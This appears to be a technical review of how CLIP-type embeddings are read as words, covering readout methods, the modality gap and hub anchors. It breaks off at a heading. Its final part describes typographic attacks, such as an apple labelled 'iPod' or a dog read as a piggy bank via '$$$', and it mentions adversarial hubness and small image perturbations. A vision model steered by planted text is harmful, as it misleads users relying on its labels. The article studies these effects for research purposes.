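# Reading image embeddings as words: text readouts and the effect of written text in CLIP-type encoders

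## How an image embedding is turned into words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the text is the image's caption and further apart when it is not. OpenCLIP, an open replication, and the SigLIP family work in much the same way, and the term "CLIP-type encoder" covers them all.

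Image and text vectors lie in one space, so the texts nearest to an image's vector, or image embedding, can describe the image. The candidate texts are text anchors, the full set of them is the vocabulary, and the list of anchors ranked by nearness is a text readout. "Text readout" is only a descriptive label; researchers speak of zero-shot classification, image tagging or concept decomposition, depending on what they do with the list. They use such lists to sort photographs, look for biases in datasets and name the internal parts of vision networks. However, these encoders also respond to written text, meaning legible letters inside the picture, so a word can be near an embedding because of an object or because of a label stuck to it. How much a readout reveals about the concepts a network has learned depends first on how the readout is calculated.

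### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first trained a network to produce each caption word by word, but it learned the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, three times more slowly than a network that predicted only which words a caption contained, in any order. So they gave the model the easier task of matching a batch of images to a batch of captions. This contrastive objective made training a further four times more efficient.

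Most later work uses a vision transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the picture into patches and adds one extra element, the class token, which gathers information from the patches layer by layer. A linear map then turns the final state of the class token into the image embedding. The text encoder is also a transformer, and a second linear map turns the state at the end-of-text marker into the text embedding. The original CLIP's text encoder takes lower-cased text, so in readouts "Apple" the company and "apple" the fruit are the same anchor unless further words separate them.

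The measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length one, so that $u_i\cdot v_j$ is their cosine. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

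The first fraction compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch and is the share that goes to its own caption. The second compares caption $i$ with every image in the batch and is the share that goes to its own image. The scale $s$ is a single number learned during training. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 (one divided by 0.07) and capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

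This loss only requires a caption to match its image better than the other captions in the batch do, so a caption can be incomplete. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa beside a lamp, "a dog" will often be enough. A cosine of 0.3 is high or low only in comparison with the cosines of other texts. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor.

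### The readout step by step

1. Choose a vocabulary.
2. Put each word into a template, such as "a photo of a ...".
3. Pass each sentence through the text encoder and scale the result to length one. With several templates per word, average the vectors and rescale.
4. Pass the picture through the image encoder and scale that vector to length one too.
5. Take the cosine between the image embedding and every anchor.
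6. Sort the anchors by cosine. To get percentages, multiply the cosines by the learned scale and apply a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the total.

The choice of vocabulary matters because a readout can only return words that are in it. For a classification test, the vocabulary is the list of class names. For open-ended description, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) takes the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public training set, and removes near-duplicates (anchors with a cosine above 0.9 to each other). *Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses 98,619 words. Even 15,000 anchors miss some concepts. Many ImageNet classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that no common one- or two-word phrase identifies, and adding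 the class names to the SpLiCE vocabulary markedly raised accuracy on ImageNet.

Odd words in a readout can also come from gaps in the vocabulary. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) mined their vocabulary for still images from ImageNet captions. They found "tokyo" as the strongest concept for rickshaws, and "casio g" among the strongest for cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes. They treat such patterns as biases, and the rickshaw case looks like one. But the watch brand could equally be the nearest substitute for "lit digital display", if the vocabulary had no better phrase.

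Templates are used because bare words are ambiguous and rarely appear as captions. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a machine and one a bird. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a dog, but a text encoder with no context may place the word nearer to an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. They also adapted the wording to the task. Adding "a type of pet" helped with pets, and putting quotation marks around the word or number to be recognised helped with tests of reading. A template therefore shifts the text embedding towards one sense of the word, which can be that the word itself is written in the picture.

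To illustrate the softmax, this invented example uses a photograph of an apple on a wooden table and a vocabulary of four anchors.

| Anchor | Cosine | Softmax at scale 100 | Softmax at scale 14.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.30 | 99.98% | 62.0% |
| pear | 0.215 | 0.02% | 18.4% |
| table | 0.18 | 0.0006% | 11.2% |
| bicycle | 0.16 | 0.00008% | 8.4% |

At scale 100, the cosine gap of 0.085 between "apple" and "pear" becomes a gap of 8.5 in the exponent. This makes "apple" $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,900, times as probable as "pear", which is why it gets 99.98%. At the scale used at the start of training, the same four cosines give "apple" 62%. A small difference in cosine can therefore look like certainty because of a multiplier that does not depend on the photograph.

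The table gets 0.0006% although it is visible in the photograph. The softmax makes the percentages add up to 100%, as if exactly one anchor could be right, so a low percentage doesn't mean that the object is missing. The percentages also depend on which other anchors are included. If a fifth anchor, "red apple", is added with a cosine of 0.31, "apple" falls from 99.98% to about 27%, even though the picture and its embedding have not changed. And if every cosine were 0.2 lower, so that none of the four original anchors fitted the picture well, "apple" would still get 99.98%. The raw cosines are therefore safer to report when describing an embedding.

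Each anchor's score is a weighted sum of the image embedding's coordinates. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats the text embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier, or "readout", applied to the image encoder's features. Information that a weighted sum cannot extract, or that lies along a direction no anchor points to, will not show up in the list.

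### From one label to a weighted sum

The simplest output is the single best label. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trains the model on the classes it chooses from. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with this method. Its five best labels included the right one in 95% of cases, so when the first label was wrong, the right one was usually among the next four.

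A list of the nearest words keeps some of that. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) shows, for each image, the ten concepts that contribute most to the prediction. But plain lists of nearest words tend to fill up with near-synonyms, because each word's cosine is computed separately. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is close to "dog", "puppy", "doggy" and "canine", and "sofa" doesn't make the list. Peirone and colleagues note that synonyms push the scores towards uniformly positive values, so far too many concepts seem present.

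SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, replaces the list with a sum. It looks for a few anchors whose vectors, each multiplied by a positive weight, add up to something close to the image embedding. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), so the method first subtracts the average image embedding from the image's vector and the average anchor from each anchor, and rescales everything to length one. Call the centred image vector $z$ and the matrix of centred anchors $C$. The ideal would be the shortest list of weights $w$ that does the job:

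$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|w\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z,Cw)\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\|w\|_0$ counts the weights that are not zero. A search through all subsets of 15,000 anchors is out of the question, so SpLiCE solves a standard substitute:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the sum. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. In the experiments, between 5 and 20 anchors kept nonzero weights. The penalty also limits synonyms. Once "dog" is in the sum, "puppy" removes little of the remaining error but adds the same penalty per unit of weight, so its weight is usually zero.

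The weights have to be positive because negative concepts are hard to interpret. "Night" can be seen as the opposite of "day", but "tiger" has no opposite. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the sums came slightly closer to the original embeddings but matched human captions less well.

The method assumes that an image's embedding behaves like a sum of the embeddings of its contents. Bhalla and colleagues tested this in a simple case by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedding the result, and finding the weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings that came closest to it. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, but the cosine between the weighted sum and the true embedding was only 0.76. At that cosine, no weighted sum of the two embeddings can account for about 42% of the true embedding's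 squared length. Uselis and colleagues, using later models and a different test, also found that the structure is only partly additive.

SpLiCE's sums lose a considerable part of the original embedding. They kept much of CLIP's accuracy on several classification tests, but their cosine similarity to the original embedding was often no better than that of sums built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic "noise". That seems too generous, because the missing part is by construction whatever the vocabulary failed to express, and their own result with the ImageNet class names shows that some of it had a meaning. Peirone and colleagues later measured a 19-point loss in ImageNet accuracy, from 61.92% with the full CLIP embedding to 42.91% with the SpLiCE sums. Their own method, GRACE, reaches 48.04%. It learns one decomposition for the whole dataset,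 which has to preserve how similar the images are to one another, instead of rebuilding each embedding exactly. SpLiCE can recover the full accuracy with 512 anchors per image, as many as the embedding has dimensions, but 512 words are too many to work as a description.

The penalty on weights is designed to set small ones to zero, so a concept can be missing from the readout and still be present in the embedding. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to a picture with a dog in the centre and to one with the dog at the edge. In the second case "dog" is no longer among the highly weighted concepts, and the paper concludes that such objects vanish from the embedding. The experiment shows that position affects the readout, but it cannot show that the dog is gone from the embedding, because the penalty may have removed a small weight for "dog".

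Written text also appears in these sums. Bhalla and colleagues infer that CLIP "prioritizes text in images over objects" from a sample decomposition whose concepts include the words on a sign, but one picture is weak evidence for such a broad claim. In another case, "benefit" ranked fifth among the concepts for ImageNet's face powder class. Benefit is a cosmetics brand whose name is common in those photographs.

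### What can go in

The arithmetic works on any vector in the shared space, including the embeddings of generated images and of text. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compares generated images with human-made ones in that space. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to prompts that an optimiser has tuned for a task, to see which concepts the tuning added.

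Parts of the encoder can also be turned into words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) takes the singular vectors of CLIP's weight matrices, roughly the main directions along which a layer acts, and projects them into the shared space. It then builds a sparse sum greedily, at each step picking the anchor that best matches what is still unexplained, refitting all the weights and subtracting the result. An extra term favours anchors related to those already chosen. The resulting lists are coherent, but partly because of this term, so their coherence is weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning. *Sparse CLIP* instead trains the encoder so that few features are active at once, and names each feature by the words that activate it most. The images that most strongly activate its "dog" feature include realistic photographs, abstract logos and written text.

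Features from a different network can also be read as words if a linear map first converts them into CLIP's space. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) fit such a map by least squares in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They run the same images through both networks and choose the matrix and offset that bring the mapped features closest to CLIP's image embeddings.

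An image embedding can also serve as a prompt without first being turned into words. In *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2023) invert the text encoder's last linear map to convert an image embedding into a prompt embedding. The image generator Stable Diffusion accepts this embedding in place of a typed prompt and produces a new picture that resembles the original, often including its scene.

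### Three claims that rest on a readout

People use readouts to support claims of very different strength, often with wording that blurs the differences. The weakest claim is that a particular text scores highest for a given vocabulary and template, which the computed scores establish without further evidence.

A stronger claim is that the embedding contains a given concept, but what this means depends on how "contains" is defined. For Mangal and colleagues, an image contains a concept when its embedding has a higher cosine with that concept than with every rival on a list, and they usually fill the list with concepts irrelevant to the image. "Contains wheels" may then mean little more than "is closer to wheels than to ears". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines the strength of a concept in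 an embedding as the cosine itself.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether that score depends on what is in the picture. For parts such as a bird's beak or a building's arches, they compared three groups of images: a class that normally has the part, with the part present; the same class with the part absent; and another class that lacks it. For birds, the average scores were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73, respectively. The score was lower for the other class but almost the same with or without the part. Images without the part scored higher than images with it in 40% of comparisons for monuments and for ImageNet objects, and in 50% for birds, the rate expected by chance.

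So the cosine with "beak" seems to measure how much the picture resembles things that have beaks. This makes a high score weaker evidence that the picture shows a beak. The embedding of a bird whose beak is hidden might still hold something beak-like by association, and whether that counts as containing the concept is partly a matter of definition. One way to test what an embedding contains is to change it and observe the effect. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in their sums for portraits of celebrities. Accuracy at telling who wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This is decent evidence that those weights carried the information about glasses, though they edited SpLiCE's reconstruction rather than the original embedding.

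The strongest claim is that the network under study has learned the concept. If that network is a separate image classifier, the words come from CLIP's text encoder through a fitted map, and either the encoder or the map may have supplied an association that the classifier lacks. Canizales and colleagues therefore erase concepts from the representation and check whether the classifier's answer changes. This links the concept to the classifier's behaviour as well as to a cosine similarity, but they note that erasing one concept can disturb others in practice.

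Letters in a picture can raise the score of the word they spell. For example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod once the apple had a paper label reading "iPod". So even when the scores are computed correctly, the highest-scoring word may name an object that isn't in the picture, and its score may not depend on any concept of what that object looks like.

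## What the geometry of the embedding space does to the nearest words

The nearest words can mislead even when a picture contains no written text. The modality gap keeps images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, and some words lie close to almost every image. Both effects shift the ranking of words in much the same way for every picture, so part of any readout comes from the geometry of the space, whatever the picture shows.

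### How far apart images and texts lie

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap on 5,000 photographs with captions from MSCOCO, a widely used captioning dataset. They averaged CLIP's image embeddings $u_i$ and text embeddings $v_i$ separately and took the difference:

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i .$$

The length of $g$ was 0.82, on a sphere where no two points can be more than 2 apart. The embeddings within each region are fairly close together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. An anchor with a cosine of 0.30, like "apple" in the earlier example, is at an angle of about 73 degrees to its image. It can be the nearest text in the vocabulary and still be further from the image than a photograph of something else is.

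In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) put images and captions into one pool and searched it for the caption of a given image, or the image for a given caption. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the right item comes near the top of the first ten results. It was 0.0002, because almost all the top results for an image were other images, and almost all those for a caption were other captions. Removing a random direction from the embeddings had no effect, but removing one particular direction from every embedding raised the score to 0.216. That direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, covering both CLIP and SigLIP.

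A text readout only ranks texts, so it would be unaffected if the gap lowered every anchor's cosine by the same amount. But anchors differ in how far they lie along the gap direction. Call that direction $v$, and let $\beta_u$ and $\beta_t$ be the coordinates of an image $u$ and an anchor $t$ along it. Then

$$u\cdot t=u_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\beta_u\beta_t ,$$

where $u_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ are what remains of the two vectors without that direction. With $\beta_u$ at its average over all images, the last term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each anchor, whatever the picture shows. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted it, 27% of the top labels changed. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, as 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The bonus therefore affects many readouts, but it isn't pure error, since the labels were slightly better with it.

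### Why the gap forms

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the starting weights and the training loss. An untrained network produces embeddings that lie in a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, an image network, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the two encoders' embeddings start out apart. Training then keeps them apart. A model that started with a gap of 1.19 ended with 1.30, and one that started with a gap of 0.04 ended with 0.75.

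The strength of this effect depends on the temperature, which is one divided by the learned scale in the softmax. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and recalculated the loss at each step. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

Later papers disagree about which of these causes are necessary. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that a gap remained in a simulation that removed the causes proposed earlier. It attributes the gap to the contrastive loss and therefore suggests the name "contrastive gap". *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes the gap to an information imbalance. A photograph shows far more than its caption mentions, which limits how closely the two can match. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive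 Learning* (2025) criticizes most of the explanations for relying on numerical examples with few data pairs.

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders with the same architecture and starting weights on images of handwritten digits, with no text. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings still ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder an embedding came from. At 0.09 the distance was only 0.07, and from about that temperature upwards the classifier did no better than chance. So a gap can arise without two kinds of data or different starting weights. The information imbalance may still widen it in real models, but it can't be the only cause.

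Mager and colleagues attribute the result to how the loss penalises misranked captions. When a wrong caption has a higher cosine with an image than the right one, the loss for that image at low temperature is roughly the difference between the two cosines divided by the temperature, so a difference of 0.05 gives a loss of about 5. Training can reduce this loss by correcting the order. If that fails, it can move all the cosines towards their average, which shrinks the difference but keeps the order. The texts then form a tight cluster at some distance from the image. This probably also explains why the cosines of neighbouring anchors in a readout often differ by only a few hundredths.

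A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better labels. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 0.70, the distance fell to 0.02, but ImageNet accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary low-temperature fine-tuning. Swapping the image and text embeddings in 1% of the pairs before computing the loss, so that some of the wrong pairs consisted of two images or two texts, gave a distance of 0.12 and an accuracy of 54.0%. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) also found that the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, while accuracy followed a different curve.

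The gap persists in newer encoders. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) shows it in six of them, including SigLIP 2 from 2025. It isn't universal, though. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), on Vietnamese image search, shows a clear gap for SigLIP but no apparent gap for CLIP. The paper suggests that SigLIP may be sensitive to its temperature and bias settings early in training, but does not test this.

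### Anchors that lie near everything

A hub is an item that turns up among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, and researchers have also measured them in cross-modal retrieval, such as searching images or videos with a text query. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) counted how often several text-to-video systems returned each video in a standard benchmark. Every system returned a few videos extremely often and others never, and neither large-scale pretraining nor extra types of video data removed the pattern. *Balance Act* (2023) reports hubs in image and audio search as well. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of CLIP's text queries. It separates good hubs from bad ones and tries to remove only the bad ones. This makes sense for readouts too, because an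 anchor such as "outdoors" may be near many photographs because it is true of them.

The modality gap makes it easier for hubs to form. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) measured cosines in ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text, audio and other inputs in one space. The centre of all the text queries had an average cosine of 0.454 with the individual queries, while images averaged only 0.311 with their own captions. An item placed at that centre would therefore usually rank above the correct image when the query is text. In a readout the images are the queries and the texts are the candidates, so the likely hubs are anchors that lie unusually close to the images.

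### Subtracting each anchor's average

The simplest correction compares an anchor's score on one image with its average score over many images. Here is an invented example for a photograph of a beagle:

| Anchor | Cosine with this image | Average over many images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| jpeg | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| beagle | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The word "jpeg" ranks first in the raw readout, with a score of 0.26. But it scores about 0.25 on every image, so this score gives almost no information about the photograph. "Beagle" scores far above its usual level, so it ranks first after the subtraction.

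Centring the image embeddings does the same thing. If $\mu$ is the average image embedding, then

$$(u-\mu)\cdot t=u\cdot t-\mu\cdot t ,$$

and $\mu\cdot t$ is the anchor's average cosine over the images that went into $\mu$. SpLiCE also subtracts the average text from every anchor, and Canizales and colleagues follow it. For a given image, this second subtraction changes all the scores by the same amount, so it affects the order only through the rescaling to length one that comes afterwards.

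In Sharma and Saxena's tests, fully centring both the image and text embeddings raised classification accuracy by 2.47 points on average, while removing only the gap direction lowered it by about two points.

Moving the image and text regions together differs from centring and can create hubs. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted every image by $-\alpha g$ and every text by $+\alpha g$, where $g$ is the average image minus the average text. This changes an anchor's score by $-\alpha\,g\cdot t$, plus terms that are the same for all anchors. At $\alpha=0.5$, the two averages coincide. The shift then subtracts half of the anchor's average cosine with images, whereas centring would subtract all of it. But the shift also adds half of the anchor's average cosine with texts, which favours anchors that resemble a typical text.

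Sato and colleagues found that the size of this bonus predicted which labels attracted the most images, with a rank correlation averaging 0.74 over ten datasets. At the worst setting, 33,804 previously correct answers became wrong, and in the average dataset five labels received 67% of these errors. When they subtracted the bonus at $\alpha=0.5$, the answers spread out again on every dataset, and most datasets recovered part of their lost accuracy. This is good evidence that the bonus helped cause the hubs.

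Centring depends on the choice of reference images. If the averages come only from photographs of dogs, "beagle" might average 0.24, and its advantage would shrink to 0.01. The corrected score measures how an image differs from the reference collection, so a concept that all the reference images share tends to disappear.

Centring also removes only an average. Sharma and Saxena could still tell image and text embeddings apart after centring in 21 of 23 cases, and the remaining structure had many dimensions. Centring subtracts the same vector from every image embedding, so it cannot undo a distortion that affects only one. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* describes changes to generated paintings that people could hardly see, because no pixel value moved by more than 5% of its range. One change moved a painting's embedding by 0.47 in the plane of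 the collection's two main directions. A shift of that size could easily change the first word in a readout where the top anchors' scores differ by hundredths.

### A readout always names something

A ranked list of words always has a first item, even when none of the words fits the image. If the vocabulary consists of "ship", "harbour" and "airport" and the picture shows a beagle, one of the three will still rank first. No single cosine cutoff can filter out such poor matches for all anchors. In the example above, a cosine of 0.25 is ordinary for "jpeg" and high for "beagle".

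Centred scores are easier to compare, but with a large vocabulary some anchors are likely to score high by chance. Suppose 15,000 anchors are all unrelated to the picture, and their centred scores scatter around zero like independent random draws with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score would typically be about 0.08, not far below the 0.10 for "beagle". The true figure would differ because real anchors are related to one another. Still, the top score from a long list needs to be compared with the top scores for pictures that lack the concept.

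In a test of bias, Liang and colleagues gave CLIP a dataset of faces and 21 labels: 14 for combinations of race and gender, four such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three such as "thief" and "suspicious person". CLIP had to choose among these because there was no label for "none of these". For white faces, the top label was related to crime in 15.5% of cases, although a portrait cannot show that someone is a thief. Enlarging the modality gap from 0.82 to 0.97 lowered this to 13.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A shift that contained no information about any particular face therefore changed some of the top labels.

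The same difficulty may explain a failed attempt to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. One researcher informally reported mapping such directions from CLIP's image encoder into the shared space and comparing them with the sentence "A photo of a ..." for each ImageNet class. The labels with the highest softmax probabilities did not explain the features. Using the directions the autoencoder adds up to rebuild the activations, with or without its constant offset, didn't help either.

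This work took less than a day, so it is only weak evidence against the method. The method may have failed for at least two reasons. First, none of the 1,000 object names is correct for a texture or style feature, but the softmax still divides 100% of the probability among them. Second, a feature direction describes a change in an image embedding, rather than an embedding itself, and lacks the average that all images share. Comparing it with uncentred anchors may therefore mostly measure how the direction relates to the text region as a whole.

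### Word order and attributes

A list of single words doesn't show which words belong together. "Red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" fit a red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere equally well. SpLiCE's weighted sums have the same problem, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Longer anchors would help only if the comparison between image and text depended on which colour goes with which object.

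CLIP-type encoders seem to handle combinations of words poorly. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) cites seven studies from 2022 to 2024 on this weakness in vision-language models. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, cited in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, claim in their paper's title that CLIP behaves like a bag of words (a collection without order) across modalities but not within one. If that is right, each encoder's embeddings keep some information about combinations, but the cosine between image and text embeddings fails to use it.

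The training task is a likely reason. A model can usually pick the right caption from a random batch without encoding that the cube was red and the sphere blue, because the batch almost never includes the same caption with the colours swapped. *Two Effects, One Trigger* confirms a related bias towards objects over attributes and links it to what captions tend to mention.

### Which descriptions lie nearest

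Esfandiarpoor and colleagues turned the usual readout around. They let a language model, Mistral-7B, write whatever text the encoder would place closest to a class of images. For a description $d$ and a set $D$ of images of the class, the reward was

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}k\cos\big(f(x),h(d)\big)-b\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $f$ and $h$ are the image and text encoders and $k$ is a constant. The KL term, weighted by $b$, measures how far the language model has drifted from its original behaviour, and penalising it keeps the text readable. The model answered 25 questions about each class, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

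The researchers did this for seven encoders from 2021 to 2023 and six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. They analysed only the 33 of 42 runs in which the finished descriptions classified images better than 80 generic templates did. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions. A text such as "click to enlarge photo of the cat" counted as uninformative because it adds nothing about cats. Informative texts counted as visual if they described appearance and non-visual if they gave only other facts, for example that the bobolink is a North American bird. In a manual check of 2,100 descriptions, the researchers agreed with ChatGPT on informativeness in 86.3% of cases and on visual content in 88.1%.

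Each range below gives the lowest and highest values across the datasets. The last column covers only runs where the informative descriptions alone clearly improved accuracy.

| Encoder | Successful runs | Informative descriptions | Visual share of the informative ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6 | 44–84% | 10–64% |
| ALIGN | 6 | 43–74% | 9–56% |
| CLIPA | 5 | 6–79% | 39–65% |
| MetaCLIP | 4 | 27–51% | 45–57% |
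| SigLIP | 6 | 5–45% | 67% (flowers only) |
| EVA | 4 | 0–37% | 31% (dogs only) |
| DFN | 2 | 0.3–23% | – |

For CLIP on flowers, 55% of the descriptions were informative and 36% of those were visual, so about one in five described what the flower looks like. The uninformative descriptions still raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.2%, close to the 73.8% reached with the informative ones. Among the informative descriptions, the non-visual ones reached 73.5% and the visual ones only 66.9%.

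The experiment by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues establishes that a text can be very near an image without describing anything visible in it. Their broader conclusion, that uninformative and non-visual text plays a major part in how these encoders represent concepts, is less well supported. An uninformative description usually still contains the name of the class, and the words around it may work like a template, making the text resemble the captions in the encoder's training data. SigLIP's descriptions often looked like photo credits or web instructions. Adding "Click to enlarge." to an ordinary template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2% to 78.2%, while CLIP's fell slightly.

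The preferred wording also varies between encoders. CLIP classified flowers with 73.7% accuracy using descriptions tuned for CLIP and 69.8% using those tuned for ALIGN. The shares in the table also depend partly on the training settings. When the researchers loosened the KL penalty for flowers and birds, the share of informative descriptions fell in most cases.

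## Tests with words written into images

Written text changes the embedding of the individual picture it appears in, so centring cannot remove its effect. Researchers can easily test for it by adding a word to a picture, keeping everything else the same and comparing the encoder's outputs before and after. When the output matches the word instead of the object, they call this a typographic attack.

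In these tests, an encoder "reads" if its embedding depends on which letters the image contains. An encoder can do this without representing what the word means, and some of the tests are designed to distinguish the two.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied individual neurons in an early CLIP image encoder. For each neuron, they optimised an image to activate it strongly and found the pictures in a dataset that activated it most. OpenAI reported that one neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

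Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, so written text can favour an anchor by association as well as by spelling it out.

Handwritten labels also caused misclassifications, as with the apple labelled "iPod". Goh and colleagues found the effect both in zero-shot classification and in linear classifiers trained on the image encoder's features. These linear classifiers don't use the text encoder, so the confusion must already be present in the image features.

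Individual neurons show only part of what the encoder represents. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. A neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" also doesn't show how well the encoder reads or how often a written label will change its answer.

### Reading letters and knowing words

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested whether the image encoder links a written word to the appearance of the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they embedded a picture of each class name printed on a white background, then gave each photograph the class whose word picture had the highest cosine similarity to it.

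| Method | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Text anchors with tuned templates | 39.47% | 63.36% |
| Text anchors without them | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Pictures of the class names | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Chance | 0.27% | 0.10% |

The word pictures did far worse than ordinary text anchors, but about 57 times better than chance for scenes and 106 times better for objects. So the image encoder tends to place a picture of the word "playground" near photographs of playgrounds. Some of the matches may come simply from matching letters with letters, since a photograph of a bakery can have "bakery" written over the door. The test doesn't separate such photographs from the rest.

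A second test checked whether CLIP can read text that has no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues made pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. CLIP matched each picture to one of 20,000 strings by comparing the image embedding with the text embeddings. The match was correct for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. When strings were matched to pictures instead, the figures were 91.46% and 79.19%. Random guessing would be right 0.005% of the time.

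A random string has no meaning and almost certainly never appeared in the training images, so the 61.77% must come from the letters. The text embedding must also preserve much of the spelling, or it could not match the image embedding. An anchor can therefore rank high in a readout because it is spelled like the writing in the picture, even if the encoder has no useful representation of what the word refers to.

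It is less clear why real words did better. Their meaning may have helped, but they also contain more familiar combinations of letters. Materzyńska and colleagues took the success with nonsense strings as a sign that CLIP processes letters separately from meanings. The result shows that CLIP can read strings that have no meaning, but it could still process letters and meaning together when it reads real words. The researchers then looked for separate directions in the embedding space.

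They also printed strings on ImageNet photographs, and CLIP's accuracy at naming the object fell from 56.72% to 33.04%. The strings were random words or nonsense and would rarely have been among the 1,000 class names, so the writing must have changed the order of the other anchors. Part of the loss may be due to letters covering the object. CLIP picked out the written string on the same photographs in 62.57% of cases for real words and 48.52% for nonsense, about 13 or 14 points less than on a white background.

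### Sentences with no matching object

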